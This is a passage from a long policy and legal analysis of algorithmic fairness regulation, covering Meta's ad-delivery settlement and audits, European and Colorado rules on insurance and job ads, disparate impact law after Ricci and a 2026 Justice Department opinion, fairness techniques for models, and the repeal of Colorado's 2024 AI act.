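In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that it and Meta had agreed on compliance targets. By the end of that year, among housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the variance would have to be at most 10% for 91.7% of ads when measured by sex and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. The two also agreed on targets for a stricter limit of 5%, and on slightly lower targets for a set that includes all ads with at least 300 impressions.

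An outside reviewer, which Meta proposed and paid and the department approved, checked the results. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) covers January to April 2023, when lower first-stage targets applied. The table gives the share of larger ads within each limit:

| | First-stage target | Result, early 2023 | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
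| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Meta met every target for the period, but none of its results would have met the final targets. Guidehouse issued four more reports by the end of 2024.

The settlement tolerates gaps in two ways. Nearly a fifth of the larger ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, by any amount. And an ad within the limit may still reach a small group much less often than a large one, as in this invented example:

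| | African American | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline share of impressions | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of this ad's impressions | 12% | 18% | 60% | 10% |

The differences are 8, 2, 10 and 0 points, so the variance is 10% and the ad passes. But African American users received 0.6 times their baseline share and white users 1.2 times theirs. Relative to the baseline, the ad was half as likely to reach an African American user as a white user, which would be an impact ratio of 0.5.

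Meta and a federal agency, not elected officials, negotiated these figures to settle a lawsuit. They drew on what Meta's existing system could achieve, which gave them a workable standard but doesn't explain why a 10% variance in housing ads is acceptable.

Measuring race adds further uncertainty. Facebook doesn't ask users for their race, so Meta estimates it from surnames and postal codes, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. If the method gives a person more than a 50% chance of belonging to a group, Meta counts them as a member. It then adds random noise to the totals to protect users' privacy.

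Guidehouse tested the effect of the noise on artificial data. The share of ads with a variance of 5% or less was 54.2% without the noise and averaged 32.9% with it. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on identical data. The noise usually makes ads look more unequal than they are, so it probably didn't help Meta meet its targets. But it can make the measured variance of a single ad badly wrong.

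### An outside test

Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues instead bought ads, as any advertiser could. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, each for a day on a budget of $20. In each pair, they labelled one copy as a housing ad, which switched the system on, and left the other unlabelled. None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads. They included ads for golf, universities and a hair product that the researchers expected to reach mainly black women.

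The system worked as intended under the settlement. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% in every unlabelled ad and below 10% in every labelled one, including 15 where it was below 5%. The system made less difference to the variance by sex, which was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the labelled ads. This makes the system look better, because the labelled ads will naturally be close to their own average. The result is still informative, since ads as different as those for hair products and golf ended up with similar audiences, but it cannot show that Meta was aiming at the right baseline.

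Equalising delivery reduced the reach of labelled ads by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it with the system on. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it narrows a gap by making people worse off and no one better off. The settlement permits it because the targets compare groups' shares and set no minimum for how many people an ad reaches.

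Imana and colleagues identify two other ways to meet the targets without helping many people:

- **Counting views instead of people.** An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has equal impressions for men and women. With a 50–50 baseline, its variance is zero.
- **Counting ads instead of audiences.** An ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. Meta could leave the largest 19% of ads uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions.

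The researchers don't claim that Meta did either of these things, and housing ads may vary less in size than political ones. Both possibilities are still weaknesses in the terms. The researchers also show that levelling down was avoidable. When they split an advertiser's budget between groups, their ads reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without agreed targets. When the researchers tested this with the hair-product ad, Black users received 60–65% of its impressions with no label, 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad and about 43% when it was labelled as a housing ad. The test was small and used only one ad, but it suggests that the enforceable target for housing ads made a large difference.

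Narayanan counts the system among the few cases in which a company largely fixed a discriminatory algorithm, but he cites these findings as a qualification. He also holds that fairness metrics are at best diagnostic tools and that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. New York uses its ratio as a diagnostic, whereas the Meta settlement uses its variance as a constraint. The comparison only partly supports his view, because Meta's target had the side effects he would expect but also changed what users saw, which New York's disclosure rule has not been shown to do. The court's oversight of Meta was due to end on 27 June 2026.

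### Meta's job ads in Europe

Two European equality bodies examined similar conduct in 2025 without using a numerical target. Both cases began with job ads that the campaign group Global Witness had placed on Facebook without targeting either sex. Facebook showed mostly men the ads for mechanics, for example, and showed mostly women the ads for jobs that women more often hold.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex in how it showed job ads to Dutch users. France's Défenseur des droits, the national rights ombudsman, reached the same conclusion about French users that October. Neither finding is legally binding.

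Under indirect discrimination law, a neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The law sets no percentage for that disadvantage. A percentage is hardly necessary when nearly everyone who sees an ad is of one sex, but an ad that goes 60% to women and 40% to men would be harder to judge. That ad complies with the American settlement if the baseline is even. A European body would have to ask why the gap arose and whether Meta could have avoided it.

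The European approach does not let Meta deliver a set share of its ads as unequally as it likes, and it gives no credit for showing one woman the same ad 100 times. But it sets no numerical target, so Meta's engineers cannot look up how much they must change, and a regulator cannot check compliance by calculation. If they want to monitor the system, they will have to choose a metric and a tolerance themselves. The value judgement that the American parties made in a published agreement may therefore be made inside the company.

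### Colorado's insurance rules

Colorado tried to combine a general standard with a numerical test. Senate Bill 21-169, a 2021 statute separate from the state's later AI law, restricts insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit or purchasing records, and of models that rely on it. An insurer violates the statute if its use of the data correlates with a trait such as race or sex and leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for a group, beyond what the link to losses and costs can justify. A gap that reflects real differences in claims can therefore be lawful.

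The legislature left the details to the state's Division of Insurance, which published a draft testing rule for life insurance in September 2023. Insurers don't usually record applicants' race, so the draft told them to infer it from names and addresses. The method is a version of the one Meta uses that also takes account of first names. Insurers would then make two comparisons between white applicants and black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants:

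- **Approvals.** A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points would lead to further testing.
- **Prices.** So would a statistically significant gap of at least 5% in the premium for each $1,000 of cover.

An insurer that crossed either threshold would have to test its outside data in more detail to find out which variables contributed to the gap. Crossing the 5% threshold would not prove a violation, and the insurer might still be able to justify the gap.

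The draft let insurers first account for a few standard factors, including age, sex, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy. If one group pays more only because it contains more smokers, the adjusted gap is zero. By putting tobacco on the list, the division would be deciding that a racial gap caused by smoking needs no further explanation, though most people would accept that smokers should pay more for life insurance.

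The draft compared approval rates rather than rejection rates. An insurer could approve 90% of white applicants and 86% of black applicants without being flagged, although it would reject black applicants 40% more often.

Mistakes in guessing race can hide a gap too. Suppose the insurer really approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of black applicants, a six-point gap that should lead to further tests. If a quarter of the people it classifies as black are actually white, and it approves them as often as other white applicants, its approval rate for the people it classifies as black will be 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 90%, or 85.5%. The measured gap is then 4.5 points, which is too small to lead to further tests. Asking applicants for their race would be more accurate, but some would refuse and others might worry about how the insurer would use the answer.

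Colorado put its governance rules into force first. Since November 2023, life insurers have had to document and oversee their use of outside data and models, and in October 2025 the division extended these duties to car and health insurers. It had still not adopted the testing rule by then, so the 5% thresholds remained a proposal. Insurers had to avoid unjustified gaps and have a process for doing so, but there was no official figure for how large a gap had to be to count as unjustified.

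### Europe's ban on pricing by sex

The European Union's experience with insurance shows that banning the use of a trait may not equalise prices.

A 2004 EU directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services barred insurers from letting sex affect individuals' premiums and benefits, but let member states make exceptions where reliable statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Young men, for instance, have more serious car accidents than young women, and women live longer than men. In 2011 a Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, challenged the exception before the Court of Justice and won. Without disputing the statistics, the Court held that an exception with no time limit contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment, and ended the exception from 21 December 2012.

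Since then, an EU insurer has had to quote the same premium to a man and a woman who are otherwise alike in every respect it considers. The rule does not limit the gap between men's and women's average premiums. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex if they are genuine risk factors in their own right. For example, a car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even if men drive more powerful cars.

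The earlier example in which the training programme accepts everyone and charges for the expected cost of failure shows how the two kinds of equality come apart. The programme could set its fees in three ways:

| | Group A's average fee | Group B's average fee |
|---|---|---|
| By group alone | $500 | $800 |
| One fee for everyone | $650 | $650 |
| By score, ignoring group | $500 | $800 |

A ban on using group membership rules out the first method. If the programme knew nothing else about its applicants, it would have to charge everyone $650, and the group averages would be equal. But it has scores, so it charges high scorers $400 and low scorers $900. Because B has more low scorers, each group's average charge is exactly what it was when the programme priced by group. Only the charges within each group change, so high scorers from B now pay $400 instead of $800.

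Something similar seems to have happened in British car insurance. In January 2017, The Guardian reported figures from the price-comparison site Confused.com showing that the gap between men's and women's average premiums had grown since the ban took effect in December 2012, with men still paying more. Many people had expected the premiums to converge. These were averages for the site's customers, and premiums were rising generally, so the figures show that the ban did not close the gap, but not that it caused the gap to widen.

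One explanation is that insurers relied more on other information. The economist Stephen McDonald, in *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'* (2015), compared British quotes for drivers in different occupations. He found signs that after the ban, young drivers in mostly male occupations paid more relative to those in mostly female ones. Occupation may itself affect risk, since some jobs involve more driving. But if insurers used it only because it indicates a driver's sex, they would be doing indirectly what the Court had forbidden. Prices alone can't always show which reason applies, because a model that predicts claims well will reflect both how much driving a job involves and the sex of the people who do it.

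Whether the ban failed depends on its purpose. If the aim was to stop insurers from judging people by their sex, it succeeded, even though average premiums for men and women still differ. A careful young man who drives a small car to a desk job no longer pays more because of other young men's accidents. The ban failed only if the aim was equal average premiums, which the Court never demanded. To achieve those, the EU would have to limit the use of mileage, engine size and other factors, or let insurers adjust prices by sex, which the judgment forbids.

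### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the data used to develop systems it classes as high-risk, but sets no numerical standard for their results. These systems include software that screens job applicants, rates people's credit, prices life and health insurance, or decides who may receive public benefits.

Article 10 requires the developers of such systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, when they cannot find or correct bias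 without it. They might then not have to guess this information, as Meta and Colorado's insurers had to.

In the training programme, the duty to examine data might reveal that the supervisors had failed to sign off some of group B's successful trainees, which an audit based on the same records would miss. If the records were accurate, whether admitting 80% of A and 20% of B was acceptable would still depend on discrimination law rather than the Act, including the rules on indirect discrimination that the Dutch and French bodies applied to Meta.

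The Act therefore leaves developers to decide which groups to compare, which metric to use and how large a gap calls for action. Technical standards may eventually give them more guidance, and the committees that write those standards would then make some of the value judgements. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

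## Does reducing unequal outcomes require unequal treatment?

Disparate impact law encourages organisations to measure their results by group. An organisation that finds a gap may change its software to narrow it. Critics of the law say that this change can itself be discrimination, and that a government violates the US Constitution when it pressures employers to make such changes.

The critics start from the fact that nearly every way of choosing among people selects some groups more often than others. They argue that employers who can be held liable for such gaps will track their results by race and sex and adjust their criteria when the gaps are too large. Someone then loses a job because the employer wanted a different racial balance, which the critics count as acting on race even if the new criteria never mention it. They conclude that because the government may not discriminate by race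 itself, it may not push employers to do so.

### The New Haven firefighters

The leading case concerns promotion exams that the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters in 2003. On the exam for captain, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both black and Hispanic candidates. On the exam for lieutenant, the pass rates were 58% for white candidates, 32% for black candidates and 20% for Hispanic candidates. All these gaps failed the four-fifths rule, and no black candidate ranked high enough for the posts then open. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city threw the results out, and white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed sued.

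In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of its promotion exams. The trial judge had seen no unequal treatment, because the city had discarded everyone's results and promoted nobody. The majority answered that the city had discarded them because of the top scorers' race. Under Title VII, an employer may do that only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. The racial gap in results did not provide one by itself, because the city had good evidence that its exams were job-related and no evidence of an equally good alternative.

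One alternative the Court considered was changing the exam weights, which closely resembles how engineers adjust a model. The written exam counted for 60% of the final mark and the oral exam for 40%. With weights of 30% and 70%, the city could have considered black candidates for the open posts. The Court found no evidence that the city would choose equally good officers with the new weights, and said that switching to them because of the racial results could break the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores. But it also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The legality of the same weights might therefore depend on whether the city chose them before the test or after seeing who had passed.

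The Court left open whether the Constitution allows disparate impact law. Justice Scalia, in a concurring opinion, wrote that this only postponed "the evil day" when it would have to decide. In his view, the law often requires employers to judge their policies by their racial results and then act on those results. He wrote that the law might be defended as a way to use racial gaps in results as evidence of intentional discrimination, but he doubted that Title VII fits this description, since an employer with honest motives can still lose.

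### The opinion of June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel adopted this defence anyway in its opinion of 9 June 2026. It relied heavily on Louisiana v. Callais, a decision from earlier that year in which the Supreme Court interpreted part of the Voting Rights Act. The Court held that a discriminatory result leads to liability under that provision only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office reads Title VII in a similar way, as forbidding only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It does not conclude that the statute itself is invalid. Instead it sets three limits on disparate impact claims, and says that Title VII needs all of them to be constitutional:

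- An employer only has to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements are job-related.
- The person suing must show that a specific practice caused the gap, and must allege facts to support this from the start of the case.
- The person suing must also prove that another available practice would narrow the gap and serve the employer equally well, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

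Under these limits, the training programme could easily defend its original cut-off, because its high scorers are six times as likely to succeed as its low scorers. In the earlier example, a practical test for low scorers raised successes from 600 to 620 and narrowed the gap. A plaintiff who proposed that test would now lose if the employer could plausibly argue that the 20 extra successes are not worth the cost of the test.

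The limit on justification is hard to reconcile with Griggs. The Office's list of presumptively job-related practices includes aptitude tests and high school diplomas, the two requirements that the Supreme Court ruled against in that case. The Office answers that the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs and then introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts are suspicious, but the Court ruled against the company while leaving in place the lower courts' finding that it had no discriminatory intent.

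The limit on causation could also make it harder to challenge software. The Office does not discuss Title VII's exception for decision processes whose parts nobody can separate. That exception may be the only way to challenge a complex model.

The Office also found the 1978 guidelines unlawful. It objected that they make a validation study the main way to justify a practice and set technical requirements that a typical employer cannot understand. It also objected that they make the employer identify which part of its process caused a gap, although the statute gives that task to the person suing. It argued that this pressure will lead employers to make decisions based on race to avoid liability. It was even more critical of separate guidelines from 1979, which encouraged employers to adopt racial goals and timetables before anyone had established a violation.

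The constitutional argument is strongest for race. Courts apply a less strict standard to laws that classify people by sex, and the Office expressly left out the federal law against age discrimination because age does not raise the same problem.

### Do employers have to match their numbers?

The usual reply is that the law does not require a quota, because an employer whose practice produces a large gap between groups can keep the practice if it can justify it. The National Women's Law Center adds in *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* that removing an unjustified barrier helps everyone it excluded. If an employer stops rejecting people with poor credit histories for a job that has nothing to do with credit, white applicants with poor credit histories benefit too.

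In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact claims, but it set limits on them. A Dallas non-profit had complained that Texas approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mainly black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court acknowledged that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions, so defendants must have room to explain the valid interests behind their policies, and plaintiffs must show that a policy caused the racial disparity. The Court also said that officials who are aware of race may still pursue their goals by race-neutral means. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge found that the non-profit had not shown causation and ruled for Texas.

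The Office quotes the warnings in this decision, while defenders of disparate impact law point to its result. The decision clearly supports the Office's limits on justification and causation. But the Court did not restrict liability to cases of likely intentional discrimination, and it said the law helps counteract unconscious prejudice as well as hidden hostility.

Employers face pressure to weaken a valid test even when they have a legal defence. The Office relies on court cases and legal scholarship rather than data on how often employers give in. About half of the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio below 0.8. That share should be much lower if employers routinely adjusted their software to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The audits also support the critics' premise that gaps are common. However, the evidence is limited because few employers have published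 an audit.

Employers would still have a reason to monitor gaps if the Office's view prevailed. The Office accepts that statistics can be evidence of intentional discrimination, for instance when the government alleges that an employer has a pattern of it. An employer worried about such a case would track the same selection rates as before, although it would feel less pressure to close a gap if it could show an innocent explanation.

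### Using group data only in training

The critics' argument also holds only if narrowing a gap requires treating people differently by race or sex. Separate cut-offs for each group clearly treat people differently, and Congress has banned them for employment-related tests.

Another method uses group data only in training. Engineers give the learning algorithm each past applicant's group and penalise it for any gap in selection rates, but the finished model decides on new applicants without data on their group. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argued that this can produce unequal treatment indirectly. In their simulated hiring data, a model trained this way used hair length, which was irrelevant to the job, because it correlated with sex. This helped men with long hair and hurt women with short hair.

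The training programme could have the same problem. Suppose that 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in the east of the city, and that this is equally true of high and low scorers. Among people with the same score, those from the east and the west are equally likely to succeed, so a model trained only for accuracy would ignore where they live. Now suppose the model must select both groups at the same rate without knowing anyone's group. The best it can do with 1,000 places is this:

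| Applicants | Chance of a place | Admitted from A | Admitted from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers in the east | 100% | 160 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| High scorers in the west | 50% | 320 of 640 | 20 of 40 |
| Low scorers in the east | 50% | 20 of 40 | 320 of 640 |
| Low scorers in the west | 0% | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 |

The programme admits 500 people from each group, and 430 of the 1,000 succeed, 20 fewer than with separate cut-offs. Twenty high scorers from B lose their places because they live in the west, while 20 low scorers from A gain places because they live in the east. Lipton and colleagues proved more generally that openly using separate cut-offs gives the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal selection.

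Formally, this model doesn't treat people differently by group, since two people with the same score and address always have the same chance. But the address matters only because it indicates group. An employer who deliberately favoured eastern addresses for that reason would struggle to call the rule neutral, and using a learning algorithm to do it makes little difference. The critics therefore have a good case against this method, at least when the model relies on features irrelevant to the outcome. A law that forbids separate cut-offs but allows this method would lead to a less accurate and less visible version of separate cut-offs.

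### Dropping a predictor

An employer can also stop using a criterion. Suppose the training programme has 840 places and admits only high scorers with a driving licence, although having a licence doesn't affect success. Of the high scorers, 720 of the 800 in A and 120 of the 200 in B have a licence. If the programme drops the licence rule and fills the same 840 places by lottery among all high scorers, it will admit about 672 people from A and 168 from B. With or without the rule, 504 trainees succeed. The ratio of B's selection rate to A's rises from 0.17 to 0.25.

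This change applies to everyone regardless of group. The 80 high scorers without a licence in each group gain a chance of a place, which illustrates the National Women's Law Center's point about barriers. However, because places are limited, high scorers with licences, most of whom are from A, were certain of a place before the change but now have an 84% chance.

If the programme dropped its scores and selected by lottery, it would also treat everyone alike, but only 350 of 1,000 trainees would succeed. The programme would have no obvious reason to do this except to change the balance between groups. Any complaint of discrimination would have to rest on that motive. The Office writes that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance.

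In these cases, an employer's motive is therefore a better test of unequal treatment than the method it uses. An employer might notice a gap between groups, investigate, and discover that licences do not predict success. Although the gap prompted the investigation, the employer's reason for dropping the licence rule would apply whichever group the rule excluded. An employer that stops using scores that do predict success has no such reason.

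### Choosing among equally accurate models

Engineers can train a model several times on the same data, changing only the random starting numbers, and get models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for particular people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose the training programme has two such models, and with either one, 600 of the 1,000 people admitted would succeed. The programme would admit 800 people from A and 200 from B using the first model, or 740 and 260 using the second. It could choose the second for its smaller gap and then apply it to everyone without knowing their group.

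At least 60 applicants from A would miss out on places they would have got under the first model. A critic could compare them to the New Haven firefighters, who also lost out because an employer preferred a different racial result. But the firefighters had studied for and taken an exam under announced rules before the city threw out their results. If the programme chooses its model before anyone applies, nobody has earned a place under the other model. The first model is also no better at finding people who will succeed, so choosing it would be just as arbitrary for the people whom only the second would admit.

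The Office doesn't discuss how an employer should choose between equally effective practices with different gaps, and its principles conflict here. It holds that a neutral action aimed at changing racial balance is discrimination, which seems to rule out choosing a practice because its gap is smaller. But it also accepts that a plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused a practice that was equally effective and had a smaller gap. If adopting such a practice for that reason were always unlawful, an employer would break the law by adopting it and could lose a lawsuit by refusing.

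The Office could reply that a refusal merely suggests a hidden motive, and that an employer who accepts is removing an unnecessary barrier. This is reasonable, but it also justifies an employer who looks for a better model before anyone sues. So changing a rule because of group results does not always amount to discrimination, even on the Office's reading of Title VII.

The four methods compare as follows:

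| Method | Uses a person's group to decide? | Same chance for the same record? | Successes before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | Yes | No | 600, 450 |
| Group data only in training | No, but may use a substitute for it | Yes | 600, 430 |
| Dropping a useless rule | No | Yes | 504, 504 |
| Choosing the less unequal model | No | Yes | 600, 600 |

When engineers choose the model with the smallest measured gap between groups, small test samples can make that gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that 20 models each select about half of applicants and have a true gap in selection rates of ten percentage points between two groups. If engineers test each model on a different 200 people from each group, the smallest gap they measure will be about two points on average. The model they pick will still have a ten-point gap when the employer uses it. Engineers can avoid this mistake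 by measuring the chosen model's gap again on new data.

### Proving that a better model exists

A plaintiff has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but the employer or its supplier has the model, the data and the engineers. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that most plaintiffs can't afford to train a comparable model, and that a judge may accept that the original model and its training data are trade secrets.

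Their solution is to show that a better model is possible without building it. They plot every possible model by its gap in selection rates and its loss, which measures how far its predicted probabilities are from what actually happened. The best available combinations form a Pareto frontier like the one Wilms and Heitz studied. If the employer's model lies on the frontier, narrowing the gap would make its predictions worse, and a less discriminatory alternative does not exist. If it lies well away from the frontier, the gap can be narrowed without losing accuracy.

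Finding the frontier for a large model normally requires training many large models. Cen and colleagues instead derived a formula for how the frontier shifts as models grow and are trained on more data. A plaintiff can train as few as seven small models, use them to fit the formula, and calculate where the frontier should lie for a model as large as the employer's. The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data its developers used, but not access to the model itself.

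So far the researchers have tested the method only on synthetic data. It also depends on using demographic parity to measure fairness and on one particular measure of accuracy. An employer could argue that neither reflects what it needs from the model. The legal difficulty may be greater, because under Title VII the question is whether the employer refuses to adopt an alternative, and an employer cannot adopt a point on a chart. The Office's stricter test would also require proof that the alternative is available and no more expensive.

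*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that build and use these models should have a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives. This would give the task to the people with the data and the expertise. It would also require companies to compare models' results by group, a kind of monitoring that critics of disparate impact law object to.

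### What the federal government has changed

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate impact liability in any law or regulation. According to the order, as the Justice Department quotes it, such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. That overstates the law, which lets employers justify such differences.

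Several agencies have since changed their rules or priorities. In December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritises disparate treatment, according to the law firm AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. The EEOC withdrew the 1979 guidelines on affirmative action in July 2026. In late October it revoked its guidance on applicants' arrest and conviction records, as Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports.

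The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. It sent the proposal to the White House for review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's published schedule projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that this could make things harder for employers, because the guidelines give them a recognised method for proving that a test is job-related. Employers would still have to prove this if an applicant sued, but no official document would explain how. Judges might still use the old methods, since these reflect decades of research and earlier court decisions.

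None of these changes amends Title VII. The National Women's Law Center says that the Office's opinion binds federal agencies but not courts, and warns that employers rely on it at their own risk. In March 2026, for example, a federal court in California rejected the Office's interpretation of a different statute, on funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states said in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate impact liability is constitutional and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. They also promised to keep enforcing the federal and state laws that provide for this liability.

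These replies concern who has the authority to change the law, and they don't show that the Office is wrong about the Constitution. After Callais, the Supreme Court could realistically adopt the Office's view. For now, private plaintiffs can still sue under the existing test, but its main federal enforcer has largely stopped using it.

### Measuring gaps without the data

On 21 July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending its demographic reports (Greene, 2026: *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report each year how many men and women, and how many people of each race or ethnicity, work in each of several broad job categories. The law firm Seyfarth calls these reports the federal government's most comprehensive source of information about who works in American companies.

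The EEOC (2026) gives several reasons for its proposal. The reports cost employers an estimated $273 million a year. The racial categories have changed repeatedly and can be arbitrary. In the 1970s, for example, official instructions moved people with origins in Southeast Asia from the "White" category to one for Asians and Pacific Islanders. The EEOC also fears that employers who see an imbalance will discriminate to correct it, and that employers who see none will wrongly assume they have obeyed the law. *Teal* supports the last concern, because the employer in that case had a good overall result and still lost.

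The EEOC goes further in its constitutional argument, claiming that a rule requiring employers to sort their staff by race is itself a racial classification, which the government can't justify without a specific allegation of discrimination. The agency would still request data on race when investigating a complaint. If courts accepted this reasoning, it could also threaten New York City's audits, which require employers to report selection rates by race whether or not anyone has complained.

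For hiring software, losing these reports would matter less than a separate item on the EEOC's agenda, which would end the agency's requirement that employers keep records that allow them to analyse their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. The reports count employees, not applicants, so they cannot show whether a model selects one group more often than another.

Without such records, an employer could not compare how two models affect different groups, and a plaintiff could not use the method that Cen and colleagues propose. The records also help detect the discrimination that critics of disparate impact law most want to stop. For example, a white applicant who suspected that an employer had secretly lowered its cut-off for other groups would need to know how it had scored and selected applicants of each race.

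States can require some of this data themselves. According to the law firm Littler, Colorado will require employers to report workforce data from July 2027, using the federal format as it existed on 1 March 2026, even if the federal government abandons its form.

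## Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and its repeal

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to put broad limits on how private companies use AI to make important decisions about people. Legislators replaced the law two years later, before it took effect. By then Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal government had challenged it in court, and the government argued that the law would push companies to equalise results across groups.

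### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, jobs, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from using an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected trait. These traits included race, sex, age, disability and limited proficiency in English.

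Companies that built or used such systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that used one, such as the operator of the training programme, had several specific duties:

- Run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
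- Complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days of a major change to the system. It had to describe the system's purpose and data, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the company had done about it.
- Review each system annually to ensure that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination.
- Notify the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused such discrimination.
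- Tell people about the system before it affected a decision. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision was entitled to the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. Penalties could reach $20,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). If a company had carried out its duties under the act, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

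### No metric and no tolerance

The act did not specify a fairness metric. An impact assessment had to list "any metrics used to evaluate the performance and known limitations" of the system, but the company chose the metrics. The training programme could have reported that its high scorers are equally successful in both groups, or its gap in selection rates or false negative rates, and the act did not favour any of these measures.

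The act also set no limit on the size of a gap and gave no guidance for cases where closing one gap opens another. The attorney general could have settled some of this by writing rules on what an assessment must contain. Otherwise, each company would have made the choice that Amsterdam's officials made for Smart Check, though less publicly. The attorney general could demand a company's assessments, but the act exempted them from the state's open records law, so the public would have seen only a summary on the company's website of how it managed the risks.

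### Two years of second thoughts

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 but, according to the National Law Review, urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect in February 2026. A month later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser asked for a delay until January 2027. In a special session that August, the legislature could agree only to postpone the act to 30 June 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) recounts this history to show that the state's own leaders doubted the law, and quotes Weiser calling it "really problematic".

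In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's, on the ground that the law might force models to produce false results. The order also set up an AI Litigation Task Force, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) explains.

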